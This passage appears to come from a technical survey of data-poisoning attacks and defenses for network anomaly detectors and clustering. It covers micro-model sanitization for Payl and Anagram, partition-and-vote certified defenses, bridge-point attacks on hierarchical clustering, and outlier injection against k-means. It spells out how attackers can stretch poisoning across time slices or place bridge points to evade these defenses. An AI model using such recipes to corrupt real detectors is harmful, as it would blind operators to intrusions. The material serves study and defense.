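Backbone traffic fits that count badly for another reason. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) studies data in which single cells of the table are wrong, such as one link's reading in one interval, while the rest of the row is fine. In many PCA methods, and in the exact solution that PCA-GRID approximates, rotating the data rotates the answer in the same way. The paper proves that no method with this property can have a high breakdown point against bad cells. If 2 percent of the readings on each of Abilene's 54 links were bad, at random moments, about two-thirds of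 the intervals would contain at least one bad reading. An attacker who sends chaff along a single flow does not spread it this way, but one who controls machines at many sites could. Nelson left such attackers out of his realistic schemes.

Engineers still fit plain PCA to traffic they cannot verify. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) protects programs that control mobile networks from backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger pattern in the input. The defense learns the normal subspace of the network's measurements and removes whatever lies outside it. Under one attack, it recovered 99.9 percent of the performance when it learned the subspace from trusted data, but nothing when it learned from unlabeled data that was 10 percent contaminated, because the poison had become part of the normal subspace. The defense could still remove triggers outside the normal subspace, although the contaminated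 subspace lay on average about 79 degrees from the clean one.

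## Cleaning training traffic by the votes of many small models

An operator who has no trusted data can try sanitization, which means removing suspect items from the training data before building the model. Recognizing suspect items takes a model of normal traffic, but the operator can only build one from the same contaminated data. Researchers at Columbia University and two other institutions addressed this problem by training many small models on separate stretches of traffic and using all of them to check every packet. They tested the method on Payl and Anagram, two detectors that examine the contents of network packets.

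### How Payl and Anagram learn

Payl, which Wang and Stolfo (2004) presented in *Anomalous Payload-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measures what share of a packet's content each of the 256 possible byte values makes up. It keeps a separate profile for each service and packet length, because a short web request looks nothing like a long file transfer. A profile holds the mean share *m*ᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of every byte value *i*. A new packet with shares *x*ᵢ gets the score

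$$d = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{|x_i - m_i|}{\sigma_i + \alpha}$$

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Payl raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The Code Red II worm usually pads its exploit with a long run of one letter, such as N. Suppose N makes up 60 percent of a worm packet but normally only 1 percent of a request, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Ignoring α, N alone then adds 59/0.5 = 118 to the worm's score. If a tenth of the training packets came from the worm, the mean rises to 6.9 percent and the standard deviation to 17.7 points, and N adds only 3. Wang and Stolfo suggested scoring the training packets with the finished model, removing the outliers and training again, but in this example the higher mean and standard deviation already hide most of the worm's deviation.

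Anagram is even easier to contaminate. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006) built it to catch attacks whose byte frequencies look ordinary. It records every short byte string, typically five bytes long, that occurs in the training traffic, and scores a new packet by the share of its strings that are not on record. Because it ignores how often a string occurred, a single copy of an attack in the training traffic puts all of the attack's strings on record, and every later copy scores zero. Lowering the threshold cannot help, because many harmless packets contain a few new strings and score higher than the attack.

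Wang and colleagues knew that Anagram did not tolerate noisy training data. Longer training at first lowered the false positive rate (FPR) needed to catch every attack, but the rate eventually rose again, even though they had filtered known attacks out of the traffic. They compiled a list of strings from virus samples and from the rules of Snort, an intrusion detector that looks for known attacks. During training, Anagram discarded any packet with more than 5 percent of its strings on the list. This does little to remove attacks that do not resemble anything on the list.

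### Slices, micro-models and votes

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, observe that a particular attack usually appears for a short time. For example, a worm's packets become rare once administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. If the operator cuts several hundred hours of traffic into slices of a few hours each, most slices should therefore be free of any given attack, even if almost every slice contains some attack.

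The method trains one small model, which they call a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then labels every packet in the data to be cleaned, which can be the same traffic or a later recording. Let *L*ⱼ,ᵢ be 1 if micro-model *i* labels packet *j* abnormal and 0 if it labels it normal. With *N* micro-models of weight *w*ᵢ, the packet's score is

$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

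The operator trains the final detector on the packets that score at most *V*, the voting threshold, and trains a second model, the abnormal model, on the rest.

With 20 equally weighted slices and a threshold *V* of 0.35, if an attack appears in 2 slices, the micro-models trained on those slices learn it as normal and the other 18 label it abnormal. The score is 18/20 = 0.9, so the operator discards the packet. If the attack appears in 15 slices, only 5 micro-models label it abnormal, the score is 0.25, and the attack enters the final model. The method stops removing the attack at 13 slices, where the score equals the threshold. In general, an attack present in a share *N*ₚ of the slices scores 1 − *N*ₚ, so the method removes it only if *N*ₚ < 1 − *V*.

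The method can thus tolerate an attack in more than half of the slices, which seems to exceed the 50 percent limit on robust estimators such as those in ANTIDOTE. It does so by discarding any packet that more than 35 percent of the micro-models label abnormal. This also removes harmless traffic, such as requests for a page that people visit only in some weeks. Lowering the threshold makes an attack harder but discards more harmless packets.

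Cretu and colleagues tried equal weights and weights equal to the number of packets in each slice. A micro-model from a quiet night has been trained on little of the site's normal traffic and will flag many harmless packets as abnormal, so it makes sense to give its vote less weight. Suppose 5 of the 20 slices are busy, with 10,000 packets each, and the other 15 have 1,000 each. A harmless request that occurs only in the busy slices scores 0.75 with equal weights and is removed. With packet weights it scores 15,000/65,000 = 0.23 and is kept. But an attack that occurs only in the busy slices gets the same score and is also kept, and an attacker could increase a slice's weight by sending extra packets in it. In the experiments, weighting by packets did only slightly better than equal weights.

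### Detection before and after cleaning

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers, *www*, *www1* and *lists*. *www1* hosted the home pages of students, and *lists* hosted the mailing lists of Columbia's computer science department. They cut the first 300 hours into 100 three-hour slices and trained a micro-model on each. They used these micro-models to clean the next 100 hours, then tested on the last 100. As a check, they also swapped the last two 100-hour parts.

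The test traffic contained 250 attack packets, all from real attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums. The same attacks had reached the servers during the training period, so the training traffic was contaminated by accident.

| Server and detector | Detection rate before cleaning | Detection rate after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
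| www, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| lists, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| www1, Payl | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| www, Payl | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| lists, Payl | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

With the list of Snort strings instead of cleaning, Anagram caught only 17 to 20 percent of the attack packets.

Anagram really did perform well on www1. *Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007), the first paper on the method, reports that it raised 776 false alarms there in 100 hours, about eight an hour, along with 99 true ones. Payl's FPR of 6.64 percent on www1 means more than 50,000 false alarms in the same period. Some of the phpBB attacks have nearly the same byte frequencies as ordinary requests, so Payl would miss them even with perfectly clean training data. Its one big drop in false alarms, on lists, came when cleaning removed a bad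 profile for packets of 161 bytes and Payl used the profile for the nearest length instead.

Cretu and colleagues proposed checking alarms automatically by sending every suspect packet to a shadow server, a heavily monitored copy of the real server, to see whether the packet takes control of it. One such monitoring system slows a web server by a factor of 44. They calculated that if only flagged packets on www1 went to the shadow server, the average response time would rise by 4 percent with the cleaned Anagram, but almost fourfold with the cleaned Payl.

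All three Anagram rates of 100 percent are for a single class of attack. Cretu and colleagues also injected Code Red and three other worms into the traffic, and both detectors caught every instance after cleaning. But the researchers had chosen the voting threshold, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.45, to maximize detection, which an operator with unlabeled traffic cannot do.

### Choosing the slice length and threshold automatically

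Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues removed this dependence on labels in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009). Slices should be short, so that an attack spoils few of them, but long enough for each micro-model to learn what normal traffic looks like. Their program reads the traffic in ten-minute windows and divides the number of new byte strings in each window by the number of distinct strings seen since the slice began. The ratio starts high because almost every string is new, then falls and levels off. The program ends the slice when a line fitted to the ratios from the last ten windows is nearly flat. The slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes for both www1 and lists, close to the three hours that had worked best when set by hand.

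To set the threshold, the program counts the packets *P*(*V*) that would survive at each value of *V* and rescales the count to run from 0 to 1:

$$p(V) = \frac{P(V) - P(0)}{P(1) - P(0)}$$

Packets that every micro-model accepts cancel out, so *p*(*V*) covers only the disputed packets. The program picks the *V* with the largest *p*(*V*) − *V*, the lowest threshold that still keeps most of the disputed packets. Suppose 900 disputed packets score 0.1 and 100 score 0.9. At *V* = 0.1 the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and at *V* = 0.9 it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the program chooses 0.1 and discards the 100 packets that score 0.9. If the largest difference is small, the votes do not separate the packets into two groups, and the program can warn the operator.

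The automatically set threshold was 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. On lists, the automatic version of Anagram matched the hand-tuned one, with 100 percent detection and an FPR of 0.10 percent. On www1 it detected 92.92 percent with an FPR of 0.16 percent, compared with 100 percent and 0.10 percent when tuned by hand. An operator would probably accept that loss, since Anagram trained on uncleaned traffic detected nothing on either server. The lower threshold also gives lists much stronger protection, because by the condition above an attack has to appear in 98 percent of the slices to survive there, compared with 65 percent on www1.

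The 2009 version also retrains whenever a new slice is complete. The new slice's micro-model replaces the oldest of 25, which together cover about 75 hours. The program then cleans the traffic of those slices again and rebuilds the detector. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues continued the test with traffic recorded months later, a detector that never updated raised alarms on about 7 percent of packets. The updating detector's alarm rate fell below 1 percent once it had adjusted.

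### Attacks that last

The method depends on attacks being brief, but an attacker can prolong one. Cretu and colleagues tested this by putting copies of one phpBB attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent on the three servers. The false positive rate did not rise, so the operator would have seen nothing wrong.

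The attacker needs very few packets, because the number of slices they reach matters far more here than the share of bad data. If one copy per slice is enough to teach Anagram the attack, then with equal weights and a threshold of 0.35 the attacker needs copies in 65 of the 100 slices. The 300 hours of www1 traffic contain roughly 2.3 million packets, so the contamination rate is below 0.003 percent.

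Retraining shortens the wait. With 25 micro-models and the same threshold, an attack survives once it appears in 17 slices, so one packet every three hours for about two days would be enough. A new kind of legitimate request needs the same two days. Unlike a boiling-frog attacker, this attacker doesn't need to take small steps, because each micro-model trains on unfiltered traffic. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues concede that it is impossible to tell a slow attack from a legitimate change using the traffic alone.

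The long attack failed when its code was polymorphic. Cretu and colleagues used CLET, a program for making attacks polymorphic, to generate 2,100 samples of malicious code. They put 20 into each of 100 slices and the remaining 100 into the data to be cleaned. Every micro-model still labeled those 100 samples abnormal, since on average 82 percent of their strings were new. Polymorphism helps a worm evade signatures, but it also keeps Anagram from learning the worm's strings as normal. An attacker who wants to poison Anagram therefore has to repeat the same bytes, at the risk that someone will write a signature for them.

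*Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a thesis by the same lead researcher, also uses the server's replies as evidence. If the server answers a request with an error page, the request goes into the abnormal model. On 85 hours of www1 traffic, this cut false alarms from 181 to 120. But Ciocarlie notes that a server may well reply normally after an attacker has exploited it.

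### Comparing notes with other sites

Cretu and colleagues' main defense against long attacks is for sites to share their abnormal models. An attack that saturates one site may be brief at another, where the small models' votes identify it and it ends up in that site's abnormal model. Sites don't share their normal models, which differ from site to site.

A site that receives abnormal models from other sites can use them in two ways. In the direct way, it deletes from its normal model every byte string that also appears in another site's abnormal model. In the indirect way, it removes the training packets that another site's abnormal model recognizes and trains again. Cretu and colleagues poisoned each of the three servers in turn with each of the four phpBB attacks in their data, leaving the other two servers clean.

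| | Detection rate | FPR | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 45–52% | 0.10–0.27% | |
| After direct comparison | 100% | 0.24–0.71% | 14–26 seconds |
| After indirect comparison | 100% | 0.10–0.26% | 11–33 minutes |

The direct way causes more false alarms because a string that is rare at one site can be common at another, and deleting it makes harmless requests look new. The poisoned row also shows that poisoning with one attack hides some of the others. The average loss over the four runs was about half, but it would have been 25 percent if each of the four attacks had hidden only its own packets. The attacks must therefore share many of their strings.

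Perfect recovery was likely in this test, since the other servers had caught the same attack. If an attacker uses an exploit against only one site, no other site's abnormal model will contain it. An attacker could also poison all the sites at once, though Cretu and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of knowledge and resources. The exchange helps when an attack hits several sites but does not poison them all. However, it also lets a malicious member of the group put a competitor's ordinary traffic in its abnormal model, which makes the competitor's detector flag legitimate requests. Cretu and colleagues mention this danger but leave it for others to solve.

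### Partition-and-vote defenses with proofs

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) later used a similar design for supervised learning and proved a result about it. A hash function, which computes a fixed number from an item's content, assigns each training item to one of *k* partitions. The defender trains one classifier on each partition, and the *k* classifiers decide each new case by majority vote.

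An inserted item lands in one partition, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then no set of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted items can change the answer, whatever they contain. With 20 classifiers and a vote of 16 to 4, the answer is safe against any 5 items. The same count holds for deletions, and altering an item amounts to one deletion and one insertion. The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger would not have worked on a cleanly trained classifier.

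The proof shows that poisoning cannot change the answer, but not that the answer is right. The guarantees are also modest. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 50,000 training images.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that majority-vote defenses assume few poisoned items relative to the training set. Even a small share can be too many, because an attacker who reaches half of the partitions with one item each may control the vote. More partitions would help, but each classifier would then learn from less data. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing slice length. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases it somewhat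 by cutting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both designs come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

How the data are divided matters as much as the vote. Hashing sends identical copies of an item to the same partition, so the repeated phpBB packet would have spoiled one of 100 micro-models. An attacker could scatter the copies across partitions by changing a few bytes in each, which would leave most of their strings intact. Dividing the data by time works better against a worm that sends thousands of slightly different copies in one afternoon, because all the copies fall into one or two slices.

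Cretu and colleagues proved no such bound. They use the votes only to clean the data, and a single detector then monitors the traffic. But the counting argument does not depend on human labels. An operator could keep 100 micro-models of Anagram and raise an alarm whenever more than half of them label a packet abnormal. If 95 of them flag a particular exploit, planting 44 packets in the training traffic could not prevent the alarm. This guarantee requires 100 checks per packet instead of one, and it does not cover an attacker with 45 packets and 300 hours to send them.

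## Bridge points that merge and split hierarchical clusters

The detectors described so far compare each new item with a model of normal data. A hierarchical clustering algorithm compares the items with one another, so an attacker who adds a few items in the right places can change how it groups the existing items. Biggio and colleagues attacked this kind of clustering because security researchers often use it, for example to spot fast-flux domains, which are domain names that criminals keep pointing at different hijacked machines.

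### Growing a tree and cutting it

Agglomerative clustering, the usual kind of hierarchical clustering, starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one contains everything. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, which records the distance at which each merge happened. To get a single set of clusters from the tree, the analyst chooses a cutoff distance and undoes every merge above it.

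The algorithm needs a rule for the distance between clusters with several members. Single linkage uses the distance between their two closest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their two farthest. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* describes the single-linkage rule as local because it depends only on the area where the clusters come closest, not on their overall shape.

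Suppose the items are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Single linkage finishes the groups 0–2 and 8–10 at distance 1 and merges them at distance 6, the gap between 2 and 8. Complete linkage finishes the groups at distance 2 and merges them at distance 10. With a cutoff of 2, both give two clusters.

Now an attacker adds items at 4 and 6. No gap between neighbors exceeds 2 any more, so single linkage puts all eight items in one cluster, and 0 and 10 end up together. The injected items are bridge points, placed between two clusters so that the algorithm joins them. If the gap is *g* and the cutoff is *c*, the attacker needs

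$$\left\lceil \frac{g}{c} \right\rceil - 1$$

of them. The number of items in the two clusters does not matter. Two clusters of 10,000 items with the same gap between them would also merge after two bridge points, at a contamination rate of 0.01 percent.

Complete linkage resists this attack because it defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their farthest items. At a cutoff of 2, no cluster can contain two items more than 2 apart, so no number of injected items can put 2 and 8 together. If the program breaks ties in favor of the original groups, those groups survive and the bridge points, 4 and 6, form their own cluster.

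### The first bridges

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, studied records about people who try to conceal what they are doing by making their records as ordinary as they can. Such records tend to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones rather than isolated outliers. In the example, single linkage adds a record at 3.5 to the group 0–2 because it lies within 2 of the record at 2. Dutrisac and Skillicorn found that many mainstream algorithms cannot detect these fringe clusters, and that a few carefully chosen records easily subvert even more sophisticated algorithms.

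Biggio and colleagues, who credit the two with the first bridging attack, set out in 2013 to make such attacks systematic. To do so, they needed a way to measure how much damage an attack does.

### The distance between two clusterings

Biggio and colleagues write a clustering as a table **Y** with a row for each item and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the item belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product **YY**ᵀ then has a row and a column for each item, and a 1 wherever two items share a cluster. The distance between two clusterings is

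$$d_c(\mathbf{Y}, \mathbf{Y}') = \left\| \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Y}^{\top} - \mathbf{Y}'\mathbf{Y}'^{\top} \right\|_F$$

The subscript *F* stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When each item belongs to exactly one cluster, the distance is the square root of the number of entries that changed.

In the example, the clean clustering has two groups of three, so **YY**ᵀ contains 9 + 9 = 18 ones. After the attack, all six original items share a cluster, so all 36 entries are ones. The comparison leaves out the bridge points. Eighteen entries changed, so the distance is √18, or about 4.24. In general, merging clusters of *a* and *b* items changes 2*ab* entries, so an attacker gains most by joining large clusters.

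The attacker wants the injected set *A′* that maximizes this distance:

$$\text{maximize } \; d_c\big(\mathcal{C},\, f_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D} \cup A')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A'| \le m, \;\; \mathbf{x}_{lb} \le \mathbf{a} \le \mathbf{x}_{ub} \text{ for every } \mathbf{a} \in A'$$

Here 𝒟 is the original data, 𝒞 is its clean clustering, and *f*_𝒟 clusters the poisoned data but returns the result for the original items only. The attacker may add at most *m* items. The limits on **a** form a box constraint, which keeps each feature of every injected item within a fixed range. The box could be the smallest one that contains all the data, for instance. In the example, the attacker could use any number from 0 to 10.

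### Why bridges also break clusters apart

An analyst who sees one huge cluster might choose another cutoff. Biggio and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that, after each injected item, the algorithm picks the cut whose result is closest to the clean clustering. A real algorithm couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the clean clustering. The assumption favors the defender, so the measured damage is the least that a given set of injected items can cause.

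The bridge points at 4 and 6 have no effect on such an algorithm, because a cutoff of 1.5 separates 2 from 4 and 6 from 8 and returns both original groups intact, at a distance of zero from the clean clustering. The attacker has to make the bridge as tight as the clusters themselves, with points at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so that every gap is 1. A cutoff of 1 or more then gives a single cluster, at a distance of 4.24. A lower cutoff puts every item in its own cluster, which removes 12 of the 18 ones and gives a distance of √12, or about 3.46. The algorithm picks the smaller distance, so an attack made entirely of bridges leaves the six original items in six clusters.

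Real clusters have uneven gaps between their points, so the damage is usually less complete. To separate two bridged clusters, the algorithm has to cut below the spacing of the bridge points, which also splits any cluster that contains a wider gap.

### Finding good bridge points cheaply

No formula predicts how a hierarchical clustering will change when items are added. The attacker could rerun the clustering with many random sets of injected items, but finding the best set this way would take a very large number of runs. Biggio and colleagues instead used a greedy attack, which adds one item at a time, choosing whichever seems best at that step.

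They plotted the objective for a single injected item and found that it peaked between clusters that lie close together. The tree already shows where those places are. If the cut leaves *k* clusters, it has undone *k* − 1 merges, and under single linkage each merge corresponds to a link between two particular items. The attacker therefore considers only *k* − 1 candidates, one on each of the broken links, and chooses among them in one of three ways:

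- **Bridge (Best)** adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering, and keeps the candidate that increases the distance most. With 100 clusters, this takes 99 runs for every injected item.
- **Bridge (Hard)** assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters beside it and calculates the resulting distance without running anything.
- **Bridge (Soft)** does the same with probabilities of membership, so that an item can belong partly to several clusters.

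The probabilities fix a weakness of the greedy approach. Suppose the cutoff in the example stays at 2, and the attacker tries the midpoint of the broken link, 5. That leaves gaps of 3 on either side, so nothing merges and Bridge (Best) measures no gain, even though a few more points would complete the bridge. In the soft version, the probability that item *i* belongs to cluster *c* is the cluster's share of all the nearby items, weighted by closeness:

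$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} e^{-\|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2 / h}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2 / h}}$$

Biggio and colleagues set *h* to the average distance between pairs of items. The objective then changes smoothly, and the attacker may start a bridge between two large, distant clusters. With a hard count, the attacker would instead start with two small clusters close together.

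### Bananas, malware and handwritten digits

They tested the attacks on three data sets, five times each with different random samples. One control attack injected random items inside the box. Another, Random (Best), tried *k* − 1 such items at each step and kept the most damaging.

The artificial data were points in a plane, arranged in banana shapes and divided into four clusters. The researchers sampled 80 points and added up to 20 more, for a maximum contamination rate of 20 percent.

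The malware data came from a system by Perdisci, Ariu and Giacinto that groups malware by the web traffic it produces, so that analysts can write network signatures for each group. Biggio and colleagues drew 475 samples at a time from a set of 1,000 that various sources, including honeypots and commercial feeds, had collected in March 2010. They simplified the system to its coarse first stage and replaced its clustering algorithm with single linkage, a change that its designers had shown to make little difference. Each sample had six features:

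- the number of GET requests, which ask a server for data
- the number of POST requests, which send data to it
- the average length of the web addresses
- the average number of parameters in a request
- the average amount of data sent by POST requests
- the average length of the replies

The initial cut, chosen using an index that rewards compact, well-separated clusters, gave about nine clusters. The attacker added up to 25 items, or 5 percent.

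The digit data set had 330 MNIST images each of handwritten zeros, ones and sixes. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 features. The attacker added up to 10 images, or 1 percent of the data.

For each attack at the full contamination rate, the table gives the number of final clusters that an original cluster is split across and the number of original clusters mixed in a final cluster. An attack that changes nothing scores 1 on both.

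| Attack | Bananas, 20% | Malware, 5% | Digits, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |

Biggio and colleagues define both figures as the maximum over all clusters, but the reported numbers only make sense as averages. For the digits, 102 overlaps between 3 original and 100 final clusters give exactly 34 per original cluster and 1.02 per final cluster. The same arithmetic confirms that the malware data started with nine clusters. The discussion of the results mentions three, but three would not fit the 20 to 25 clusters that the best attacks produced.

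On all three data sets, the strongest attacks mainly split clusters. The banana data went from 4 clusters to between 7 and 14, depending on the method. Bridge (Best), which reran the clustering for every candidate point, mixed the original clusters more than the methods that estimated the result, but it split them less and did less total damage to the malware clustering. Rerunning was therefore worse than estimating, because the exact results discouraged the attacker from starting long bridges.

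Random items had some effect on the banana dataset, where 20 points in a small area are likely to fall between clusters. On the malware dataset, the algorithm put each random item in its own new cluster and left the existing clusters unchanged.

The digit clusters were the most fragile. Two bridge images among almost a thousand (0.2 percent) raised the number of clusters to 100, the most the experiment allowed. The final clusters were nearly pure, so zeros were still grouped with zeros, but in dozens of fragments. Random images had no effect, because with 784 features a random point almost certainly lies far from all the others. More features therefore protect against random attacks but make carefully designed ones more effective. The bridge images that worked looked like blends of the two digits they were meant to join, such as a zero and a six.

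### Hiding items inside another cluster

Bridges can also help in an integrity attack, where the attacker hides chosen items without ruining the clustering. Biggio and colleagues added a cluster of 100 threes to the other digits and tried to get the threes grouped with the sixes. They moved each three in a straight line toward the nearest six, by a distance of at most *d*_max. They used Euclidean distance over all the pixels, whose values range from 0 to 1, so a move of 3 corresponds to switching 9 pixels from black to white and a move of 4 to switching 16.

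The algorithm again chose the most favorable cut, here the one that best kept the threes in their own cluster. At first the threes broke into two or three small clusters. When *d*_max was between about 3 and 4, they merged with the sixes, while the zeros and ones stayed separate. The altered images still looked much like threes.

The attack became less effective when the changes grew larger than 4. The number of clusters rose to four again, and some threes separated from the sixes. Biggio and colleagues explain that some of the moved images had been acting as bridges for the others. Once these images moved closer to the sixes, they left a gap where the algorithm could split the cluster. The researchers suggest that an attacker could build the bridge by altering only a few threes, but they did not test this.

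### Attacking complete linkage

Biggio and colleagues attributed much of the vulnerability to the single-linkage distance, which depends only on the closest items, and warned against applying their results to other algorithms. Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) therefore devised a separate attack for complete linkage in *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*.

Under complete linkage with a fixed cutoff, a chain of bridge points cannot join distant clusters, but an attacker can exploit the order in which items merge to split a cluster. Suppose the cutoff is 2 and the attacker adds 2.9 to the numbers 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The algorithm merges 2 and 2.9 first because they are now the closest pair, and then merges 0 and 1. Complete linkage measures the distance between these two clusters from 0 to 2.9, which exceeds the cutoff, so 2 stays separated from 0 and 1. Single linkage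 would have added 2.9 to the original group without splitting it. An analyst using complete linkage could reunite the group by raising the cutoff to 3.

*Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) reports that its attack was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same kinds of data used to test the single-linkage attack. Switching from single to complete linkage blocks simple chains of bridge points but does not make the clustering safe.

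### What the attacker has to know

All of these experiments assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, including the data, the linkage rule and how the program chooses the cut. The data are probably the hardest of these to obtain. An attacker who collects a substitute sample may still fail, because a bridge has to connect to items in the analyst's data. Suppose the attacker's sample contains 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the analyst's sample lacks the 8. Bridge points at 4 and 6 then leave a gap of 3 before the 9, and the attack fails. The attacker could guard against this by spacing points 1 apart from 3 to 8, but this takes six points instead of two.

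Biggio and colleagues did not measure how much damage an attacker with partial knowledge could do. Their random attack, which uses only the range of each feature, gives a rough lower limit on that damage, and it had no effect on the malware and digit data. An attacker with a good substitute sample would presumably do more damage than the random attack and less than the bridge attacks. How much less probably depends on the number of features, because small errors in placing a bridge point matter more when they can occur in hundreds of dimensions.

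Other assumptions understate the danger, since no real defender can make the ideal cut and a greedy search can miss better attacks. The attacker must also turn each chosen point into a real item. Biggio and colleagues did not find this a significant problem with their data, because a malware author can easily send more or longer requests. They expect it to be harder with more complicated features. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) applies the same bridge heuristics to malware grouped by its behavior.

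Later researchers dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the clustering algorithm. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) notes that the earlier linkage attacks all made this assumption. It describes an attack on clustering algorithms in general that alters existing items instead of adding new ones. In the published version, Cina, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2022) report that the attack matched or outperformed an earlier leading attack.

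### Watching the tree for a collapse

Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, concluded from this research that no linkage method seems to be immune by itself. They proposed checking each new sample before it enters the database and rejecting it if it suddenly makes the tree much simpler. Their measure is a form of entropy. For *n* items, it is

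$$H = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{T}{M}$$

*T* is the number of ways to connect all *n* items into a single network without loops, which is *n*ⁿ⁻². *M* is the number of these networks with the smallest possible total length, where the distance between two items is the distance at which the algorithm puts them in the same cluster. A cluster tree with many levels allows few such networks and has a high entropy. If all the items merge at the same distance, every network qualifies and the entropy is zero.

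The six numbers can be connected in 1,296 ways, of which 81 have the smallest total length, so the entropy is (ln 16)/6, or about 0.46. If the attacker builds the tight bridge by adding points at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in that order, the entropy stays between 0.45 and 0.49 for the first four points and drops to zero at the fifth. A defender who rejects the fifth point keeps the two groups apart.

The loose bridge is harder to detect. The point at 4 raises the entropy to 0.56 and the point at 6 lowers it to 0.49, slightly above where it started. The measure depends on the order of the merges and not on their distances, so it barely changes under an attack that works only because the analyst keeps the cutoff at 2. A genuine new malware sample that lies between two families could also cause a collapse, and the defender would reject it too. Guralnik and colleagues claim only that their scheme can withstand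 simulated attacks like those of Biggio and colleagues. They expect real systems to need more elaborate methods, especially systems that also learn from the data how to measure distance.

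## Attacks on k-means, density-based and deep clustering

An analyst who knows how many groups to look for can use k-means instead of building a tree. The algorithm starts with *k* centers, assigns each item to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimize the total squared distance between items and their nearest centers, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best.

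### One point that takes a center for itself

With *k* = 2, the best centers for the numbers 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 are 1 and 9, and the total squared distance is 4. If an attacker adds 1000, *k*-means first assigns it to the center at 9, which moves to 256.75, the mean of 8, 9, 10 and 1000. The numbers 8, 9 and 10 are now closer to the center at 1, so they join the other cluster. The 1000 ends up with its own center, and the six original numbers share one at 5. The total squared distance is then 100, compared with about 737,000 if the two original groups had stayed separate.

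Adding more clean data gives little protection. With 10,000 real items in each group, merging the groups adds 320,000 to the total, but leaving the 1000 poisoned items in one of them adds about 982,000. A program that tries several starting positions and keeps the result with the lowest total will therefore probably still merge the groups.

Limits on feature values stop this attack. With the six items, a single injected number takes a center only if it exceeds about 20.3, so accepting only values from 0 to 10 blocks it. The limits have to be tight, since two points at 20 would also be enough. They must also be set independently of the data being clustered, or the injected 1000 would become the upper limit. Within the range from 0 to 10, the attacker needs far more points. Adding 400 at 9 and 400 at 10 minimizes the total squared distance when there is a center near each of those values, which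 leaves 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 in one cluster.

Trimmed k-means needs no fixed range. The analyst decides how many items to leave out, and the program searches for the centers and omissions that together give the smallest total. If it may omit one item, it drops the 1000 and the total returns to 4. But if the attacker adds two points at 1000, the smallest total comes from keeping both, dropping a real item such as 10, and merging the other five. The analyst therefore has to trim at least as many items as the attacker can add. Trimming more can also do harm, because the program may discard a small genuine cluster and use its center elsewhere.

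### Moving one point so that others follow

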